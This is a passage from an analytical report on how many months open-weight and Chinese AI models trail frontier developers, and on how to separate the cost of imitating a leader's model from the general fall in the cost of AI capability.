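People often mix definitions in this way, because the follower may publish only its run cost while outsiders estimate the leader's total. *LLMs4All*, for example, compares DeepSeek's $5.6 million with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for training GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. Even if both figures are run costs, the difference partly reflects almost two years of falling prices.

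The 0.09 is also not an imitation cost ratio, because DeepSeek was not copying Llama. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* credits much of DeepSeek's efficiency to techniques such as a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek had developed its own version of this design. A low ratio can mean that the follower learned from the leader or that it was better at training models, and the accounts alone don't show which.

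### Failed attempts and unannounced successes

Failed replications are seldom written up as papers, and companies have even less reason than hobbyists to announce that they failed to match a rival. Leahy's shortfall is public only because he added a warning to his code. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group he co-founded, set out to replicate GPT-3 and had reached 20 billion parameters when Rethink Priorities surveyed the field in 2022. *Best Practices for Finetuning Large Transformer Language models* (2020) mentions another near miss, a copy of the smallest GPT-2. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21, compared with 17 for OpenAI's version, and its developer had trained it for about an eighth as many steps.

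Counting only successful replications makes replication look cheaper and more certain than it is. Suppose five teams each spend $1 million trying to copy a system, and one succeeds. The published cost of replication will be $1 million, although the teams spent $5 million in total to get one copy. A follower deciding whether to try should care about the $5 million. Nobody knows how many failures there are for each published success in AI. Tanksley and Wunsch cite a survey of 1,500 scientists in which more than 70 percent had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment, but the survey covered all of science and counted anyone who had failed even once.

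The lags have the opposite bias, because the strongest followers often don't announce that they have caught up. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind did not publish Gopher for another year. Meta's 23 months are the time to the first open and deliberate replication of GPT-3. A race modeller who used that figure as the follower's lag would have put DeepMind 16 months too far behind.

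## How many months AI followers trail the leaders, 2024 to 2026

A replication project shows when one team copied one system. Since 2024, evaluators have also measured lag more broadly, by how long a follower takes to match the leaders' scores on a range of tests, whether or not it was copying anyone.

To measure the lag, an evaluator takes the follower's score, finds when a leading model first reached that score, and counts the time from then to the follower's release. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

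This figure is less exact than it looks because the leaders advance in jumps. The last leading model that Kimi K2.6 overtook was OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored slightly lower, at 150.0, in August 2025. An evaluator who compared Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5, instead of with the first leading model still ahead of it, would report a lag of more than eight months.

Either way, the lag measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, and nobody could measure Moonshot's lag at GPT-5.5's level until Moonshot reached it.

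Some evaluators compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons often give similar results because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. But some of Alibaba's models are closed, and some of OpenAI's and Amazon's are open-weight.

### How different tests become one scale

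Evaluators stop using a test once most models get nearly everything right, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gets around this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses its simplest version:

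p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's capability and d is the task's difficulty.

Suppose model A solves 50 percent of an old test whose tasks are all equally hard, and model B solves 73 percent. The formula then puts B one unit above A. On a newer, harder test, B solves 50 percent and model C solves 73 percent, so C is one unit above B and two above A. A and C never took the same test, but they can be compared because B took both. The formula also predicts that C would solve 88 percent of the old test.

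For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains: cyber (hacking skills), software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scaled the scores so that a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

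The ECI also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but it uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on each task. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, so an ECI score that is 5 percent higher does not mean a model is 5 percent more capable.

Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling its benchmark scores and refitting the index each time. In its 2026 estimate, an open-weight model counts as caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is lenient because a model can meet it even when the best estimate of its score is several points below the leader's.

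### The estimates so far

In November 2024, Epoch AI first estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about a year. That estimate predates the ECI and relied on individual benchmarks and training compute. In October 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

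Most of the difference between the twelve-month and three-month estimates probably comes from the method. The second estimate is an average for January 2023 to October 2025, which covers much of the same period as the first, so the two do not show that the lag fell by nine months within a year. The lag also varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet after one month.

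For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the leaders by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points. This time it calculated the lag for every day of the period. The lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required an open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the earlier leader's.

CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. But by DeepSeek's own published results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

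DeepSeek and CAISI both have an interest in how large the lag appears. DeepSeek wants people to use its model, and CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary said that "American AI dominates" in NIST's announcement of an earlier evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible than one based on tests that a developer picked for its own report.

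CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered a newer open-weight model from another Chinese company. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a little over four months before GLM-5.2.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model, GLM-5.2, on cyber alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of the ECI and found that the successor model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found that open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on a September test of reasoning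 about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

The most recent estimate is one of the shortest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis meant for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leaders when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

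| Published | Source | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Separate benchmarks and training compute | About 12 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI | 3.5 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
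| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

These estimates are not fully independent, since evaluators often use the same public benchmarks and some estimates repeat earlier results. For instance, the range of four to eight months in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* comes from external data.

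### American developers are followers too

The leading American developers also take time to match one another. The table shows how many months each developer took to reach the ECI scores of GPT-5 (150.0, on 7 August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, on 18 November 2025), based on data that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Developer | Months to GPT-5's level | Months to Gemini 3 Pro's level |
|---|---|---|
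| OpenAI | First | 0.8 (GPT-5.2) |
| Google | 3.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | First |
| Anthropic | 6.0 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Meta | 8.0 (Muse Spark) | 4.6 (Muse Spark) |
| Moonshot | 8.4 (Kimi K2.6) | Not reached by late May 2026 |

Meta had far more money than Moonshot, but its closed model reached GPT-5's level less than two weeks before Moonshot's did. American developers do not always have short lags, and in December 2026 Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost six months behind the leaders, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

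These lags are sensitive to tiny differences in score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5 in November 2025, and counting that as a match would cut Anthropic's lag from 6.0 months to 3.6. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the lags between the American leaders are rough.

The top ECI score passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. GPT-4, by contrast, had held the top score longer than any other model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points. Fable 5.1 was then less than two months old, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra already scored higher than both.

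A race model with one permanent leader and one permanent follower therefore describes these companies poorly. It fits somewhat better, at least for this period, when the top American developers are grouped as the leader and the top Chinese developers as the follower.

### Why the figures differ

Followers usually trail the leaders by less on public tests than on private ones. One analysis of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 dated comparisons, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, sometimes by accident, or adjust it until it does well on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44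 percent and Claude scored 60 percent.

Some of the difference may come from how evaluators run the private tests. They often avoid the Chinese developers' own services to keep the questions secret, and instead use other hosting companies, which may run the models badly. CAISI ran the models on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results. Even then, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

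The measured lag also depends on which skills are tested. On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two leading American models all scored above 90 percent, so these tests could hardly show a lag. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks. But in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. If followers do trail by more on long tasks, though, short tests understate how far they are from the systems that race models usually describe.

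Changing the tests can change the estimated lag even if the models stay the same. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but much of the apparent improvement may come from a change in the tests and from the jumps between the American models that CAISI used for comparison. The two models scored within about two percentage points of each other on the seven benchmarks outside cyber that CAISI reported for both. GLM-5.2 was better at cyber, but its evaluation also left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had done badly.

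Index scores also change when evaluators add new results. In the October 2025 version of the ECI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.1 and OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2, so Google had caught up with o3 within two months. In the May 2026 version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.7 and o3 scored 147.3. By those scores, Google apparently did not catch up until it released Gemini 3 Pro, seven months after o3's release.

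All these lags are measured against the best public models, because evaluators can rarely test a model that its developer keeps in-house. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it almost four months later. Counting from the release instead of the announcement would make a follower's lag almost four months shorter, although OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

Followers have unreleased models too. The lag between the best internal models equals the public lag, plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower does. If the public lag is four months, and the leader holds its model back for three months and the follower for one, the internal lag is six months. The internal lag matters more in a race where developers use their best models to speed up their own research, but no one has measured it.

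Timing also explains why the same model can be reported as both 64 and 93 days behind. Until a follower releases something better, its lag grows by a day every day. Suppose a follower is two months behind at each release and releases a model every six months. Its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. Raschka's 64 days is a lag at release, while Epoch AI's four months is an average over time, so Raschka's figure should be shorter even if both use the same tests.

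### Converting points into months

A gap in points corresponds to fewer months when the frontier moves faster. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top ECI score rose from 150.0 to 159.4, or about 1.1 points a month. It then rose much faster. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which works out at about 2.2 points a month since April. For a follower 8 points behind, the lag is

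8 ÷ 1.1 = 7.3 months at the earlier pace

8 ÷ 2.2 = 3.6 months at the later pace

If the leader's rate of improvement doubled, a follower that stayed 8 points behind would seem to have halved its lag in months without gaining any points on the leader. A follower could also stay four months behind while the gap grew from 4.4 points to 8.8.

The later pace is uncertain because it is measured over less than seven months, using scores from different versions of the index. But other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the Chinese commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026).

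Epoch AI applied the lenient 5 percent rule to its four-month lag but not to its 8-point gap, so dividing the points by the months overstates the frontier's speed. The result is 2 points a month, almost twice the actual pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The stricter lag of six months gives 1.3 points a month, which is much closer. A modeller who needs both numbers should take them from the same rule.

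### Is the gap widening or closing?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many people concluded that the gap had almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Kimi K3 also beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

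A week later, an assessment by British and American government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, was less favorable to Kimi K3. The model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. Arena's voters judge whether they like an answer, which is a poor guide to whether a model can finish a long and difficult job. Still, Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier.

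In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The newspaper is state-owned, but the bigger problem is that a small percentage gap can still mean a lag of several months. Epoch AI found an 8-point gap in early 2026 that was only about 5 percent of the leader's score but corresponded to a lag of four to six months.

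Better evidence that the gap has closed comes from evaluators who used the same tests throughout. On an unchanged set of 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) presented the result as a sign of convergence. On the index that Raschka used, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in July 2024, so these figures show no clear long-term trend.

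Most of the evidence that the gap is widening comes from harder tests and newer American models. At the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions to its main index, which is separate from the one Raschka used. On the revised version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. 祁 points out that the Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and now ranks twelfth.

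This is good evidence that the old index understated how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leaders on demanding work. It doesn't show that the gap has grown, because earlier Chinese models might have done just as badly on the new tests. To find out, Artificial Analysis would have to score DeepSeek-R1 and the leading models of January 2025 on the revised index and compare that gap with today's.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks, which covers a longer period, found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and then grew on both public and private tests, at least until the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate also rose, from three months to four, but four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate.

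The cyber results could fit either view. AISI warned that the shorter lag it found might not last, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had seen in April 2026, and the open-weight models it tested had caught up only with earlier models. Barry's October estimate of six to seven months would be expected if open-weight models had still not matched those jumps, but it comes from different tests and can't be compared directly with AISI's figure.

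Some observers expect the gap to grow further. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The measurements so far don't settle whether the gap will grow. On public tests, the best open-weight models have mostly been two to six months behind since mid-2024, with no clear trend. On private tests and long tasks, the lag has more often been six to ten months, and the evidence that it has grown is stronger, though still thin. The next useful measurement will come when an open-weight model matches Claude Fable 5.2. If that happens before February 2027, the lag at that level will be under three months. If it takes until summer 2027, that would support the view that the gap is growing.

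## Separating imitation from the falling cost of AI capability

Mansfield divided the imitator's cost by the innovator's. When costs are falling for everyone, this ratio makes imitation look cheaper than it is, because the original developer would also pay less if it repeated the project a year later.

The general fall in cost can be very large over several years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 might have come from four sources: 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips. This breakdown is a guess by someone with no experience of training language models. OpenAI, which developed GPT-2, could have made all four savings too.

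A developer with a small budget can match an old model without any leakage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that spends the same amount on training every year. Its effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods, still grows each year by a factor of g_a × g_h, where g_a is the improvement in algorithms and data and g_h is the improvement in computing per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts g_h at 1.49 a year since 2023. If g_a is 3, a developer with a twentieth of Alder's budget will match Alder's current model in two years, using only methods and chips available to everyone.

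To separate the two effects, a modeller can write

observed cost ratio = true imitation cost ratio × general cost decline

or, in full,

(copy now ÷ original then) = (copy now ÷ original repeated now) × (original repeated now ÷ original then)

"Original repeated now" is what Alder's project would cost if someone repeated it from scratch with today's chips and general methods, but without knowing Alder's results. The equation is always true because that cost cancels out. Nobody observes the cost, so a modeller has to estimate it from a yearly rate of decline. If costs fall by a factor of f each year and the copy comes t years later, the true ratio is the observed ratio multiplied by f to the power t.

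### How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The longest record comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula relating how badly a model predicts text to its size, its training data and its date. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of error halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. But halving times from 2 to 22 months were also plausible (a 64-fold to 1.5-fold drop each year). The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not the later training that teaches models to reason, so it is a better guide to past progress than to the rate in 2026.

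Ho has since questioned the estimate. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's review for Epoch AI, points out that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the better laboratories also train the larger models, the formula will count some of the benefit of their better methods as an effect of model size. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the real growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate, and Ho conceded that this could be a devastating rebuttal.

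The efficiency gain from a method can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older language model design it replaced, in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that switched to the Transformer once and then kept building larger models would therefore appear to make algorithmic progress every year without inventing anything. The paper's results imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10²³ operations, but no experiment exceeded 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-thousandth of that.

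Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with the kind of combined capability score that underlies the ECI. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is how strongly capability responds to computing power, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size. It averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

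e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = 5.9

or roughly sixfold. This depends heavily on a few models, because each family has only four. The first two families give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no decline at all to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, whose training figures don't include the larger model they learned from.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives much higher figures. Its author, Aaron Scher, estimated how quickly the minimum training compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he chose several scores on an Artificial Analysis index and, for each score, fitted a line through the models that successively set the record for reaching it with the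 least training compute. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The main objection is that each line is based on only a few models. One line fell 30,000-fold a year. In an even more extreme example from Ho's review, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold drop every month for a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. The gap between the two models may only show that xAI used more compute than it needed. Newer models also tend to use more compute on each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out, and their developers may have tuned them to the tests.

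Other estimates track the cost of running a model instead of training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks in 2024 and 2025, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that fall came from sellers cutting their margins. To remove this effect, they looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, so competition should keep prices near cost. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about threefold a year. For one set of science questions, the figure was 3.22, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

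This is close to the threefold decline for pretraining, but the similarity is only weak evidence for either number, because running costs can fall as developers get better at making small models, even if training a large one costs as much as before.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The rate was 75-fold when a model had just reached the score and 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and it would be a mistake to apply the early rate to a developer's costs. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell only about twofold a year after adjusting for quality, and that the price of a completed task did not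 fall at all, because newer models use more tokens.

Policy documents reflect this disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2- to 6-fold annual decline in the computing power needed for a given level of performance, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites a 3- to 60-fold decline.

### A copy at 5 percent of the original cost

Suppose Alder spends $100 million on a system and Birch matches it twelve months later for $5 million, so the observed ratio is 0.05. The table shows the true ratio at four rates of decline. The training estimates are in operations, not dollars, so the third column adds the 49 percent yearly improvement in chips. The last column gives the ratio without the chip improvement if Birch took only four months.

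| Yearly fall in cost | True ratio after 12 months | After 12 months, including cheaper chips | True ratio after 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 6-fold | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 16-fold | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 60-fold | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.20 |

If the cost of AI capability fell threefold a year, Birch paid 15 percent of what it would have cost to repeat Alder's project. If it fell sixtyfold a year, Birch paid three times the cost of repeating the project and would have done better to ignore Alder. These estimates differ by a factor of twenty after a one-year gap. They would differ by less than a factor of three after four months, and after two years they would range from 0.45 to 180 times the cost of repeating the project. Quick replications are therefore much better evidence about imitation than slow ones, however carefully someone has recorded the costs.

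The rates from Scher's analysis are a poor choice for this correction because they already include some imitation. They follow whichever developer reached a capability level most cheaply, and some of those developers trained on the outputs of stronger models. Birch's system could be one of the data points behind them. A modeller who uses these rates will subtract much of the imitation they wanted to measure.

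The sixfold estimate fits better because it leaves out distilled models and follows the most capable ones. For copies made up to 2025, three- to sixfold seems the most defensible range, which puts Birch's true ratio at 0.15 to 0.30, or 0.22 to 0.45 after adjusting for cheaper chips. Three- to sixfold could still be too low, since Ho's own best guess in 2026, counting all stages of training, was tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50. A tenfold figure would make Birch's ratio 0.50 before adjusting for chips.

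The adjustment for generally falling costs may need a higher rate for copies made in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that a measure of prediction error in OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The newer models may have had more computing power, so this figure doesn't measure efficiency alone. But if better methods account for even part of the change, estimates from older data will understate the general decline in costs and make imitation look cheaper than it is.

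The correction also depends on which costs are included. The training estimates are all for computing power, and salaries don't fall sixfold a year. Suppose $60 million of Alder's $100 million went on computing and $40 million on staff and data. A year later, at the sixfold rate, the computing would cost $10 million and the rest would still cost $40 million. The general decline would then be twofold, from $100 million to $50 million, and Birch's true ratio would be 0.10 instead of 0.30.

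If the bills cover only the final training runs, the computing rate applies in full. Neither bill includes failed experiments, so skipping them can't explain a lower bill for Birch. A true ratio far below 1 would then mean that Birch had better methods than the rest of the field, or that it had used something like Alder's outputs. The final run of Meta's OPT-175B cost 0.14 times as much as GPT-3's, but it came 23 months later. If costs fall threefold a year, the true ratio is about 1.15, so the apparent saving disappears.

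### Part of the general decline is leakage

Subtracting the whole general decline in cost also removes some imitation, because part of the decline happened when followers learned from leaders. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes the two largest gains it identifies to the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Researchers at Google published the first in 2017, and Google's DeepMind published the second in 2022. The other innovations the paper tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold, according to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the work. If those results are right, a modeller who treats all shared progress as background would leave out two of the most valuable transfers of knowledge in the history of language models.

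Fogelson and colleagues' model has this limitation because it assumes the same growth in algorithmic efficiency for every developer, regardless of who paid for it. That assumption works for predicting what a small developer can afford, but not for estimating how the developer would manage if the leaders stopped publishing.

At the sixfold rate, Birch saved between 70 and 95 percent. The lower figure comes from removing the whole decline, which raises the ratio from the observed 0.05 to 0.30, and the higher figure from removing none of it. Suppose Alder's published methods account for a factor of two in the sixfold decline, and chance discoveries and other developers for the remaining factor of three. Only the threefold part would have happened without Alder, and removing it gives a ratio of 0.15, so Birch saved 85 percent because of Alder. None of the estimates divides the decline in this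 way, so a modeller can usually give only the two ends of the range.

Distillation makes it harder to separate imitation from falling costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation is the main reason running costs have fallen, because each new generation of large models helps to train better small ones. Price data don't distinguish between OpenAI distilling its own large model into a smaller one, which involves no leakage, and Birch distilling Alder's model by training on its outputs, which does.

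### How much technique there is to leak

One way to put a limit on leakage is to ask how much of a leader's advantage comes from knowledge at all. A rival can copy a training method much more easily than it can obtain another hundred thousand chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts:

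ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the score, adjusted for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which avoids the problem that scores can't rise above 100 percent.
- c is the computing power used in training, and β is its effect.
- δ is progress shared by all developers in a given period.
- ν is the advantage of a particular developer, or its "secret sauce".
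- ε is whatever remains, such as fine-tuning that suited one model to the test.

Any of the last three can be converted into an equivalent amount of computing power. For example, β is 0.789 and shared progress between the first and last periods is 0.692, so better shared methods had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or 7.5.

Spread over the roughly 20 months between the middles of those periods, the 7.5-fold change averages about 3.5-fold a year. That isn't a reliable yearly rate, although it would fit the earlier estimates. The regression gives the middle period a value of 0.702, slightly higher than the last, so on these figures all the shared progress came before mid-2024. Developers may have shifted their efforts to reasoning models, which the analysis leaves out, or the data may be too noisy to date the progress.

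Training compute explained most of the performance of frontier models. Its share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, which alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. The actual increase was only 2.5 because GPT-4.5 performed relatively poorly for its training compute.

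Below the frontier, technique mattered far more. The smallest model from a major developer to score 15 percent needed one-fiftieth as much computing power at the end of the period as at the start. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as the small developers that Mertens and colleagues used as a baseline. Even within one developer, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, so copying a company's general approach does not guarantee matching its best model.

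Nvidia and Microsoft had the largest advantages, at about 61 times the baseline, though neither had the most capable models. OpenAI's advantage was about 10 times and DeepSeek's 2.3. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which it trained partly on synthetic text. Developers often use a larger model to write such text, and the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger one. Some of what looks like secret sauce may therefore be capability that the developer took from another model.

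The frontier result probably overstates the role of computing power today. The data behind it end with GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tests and probably took less computing power to train. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, and found that frontier progress depended less on scale when they included them, though scale remained the largest factor. Their computing figures for the leading closed models are outside estimates, but dropping those models did not change the main pattern.

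With that caution, the results can illustrate how much of the gap a follower would close if all of a leader's techniques leaked. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.805 and DeepSeek's is 0.282. The difference of 0.523 is equivalent to using about 4.6 times as much computing power. If the two companies had equal computing power, a follower in DeepSeek's position that learned all of OpenAI's techniques would close the whole gap. With a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the follower would start another 0.789 behind, and the leak would close 40 percent of the gap. With a hundredth, it would close 25 percent. These percentages are only illustrative, because the uncertainty in OpenAI's effect is almost as large as the effect itself.

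The follower might gain even less if the leaked methods work best in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 at 10²⁰. A developer limited to small runs would gain little from stealing that design. It would gain much more if it later got the chips for large runs, so export controls and secrecy may each work better when the other is in place.

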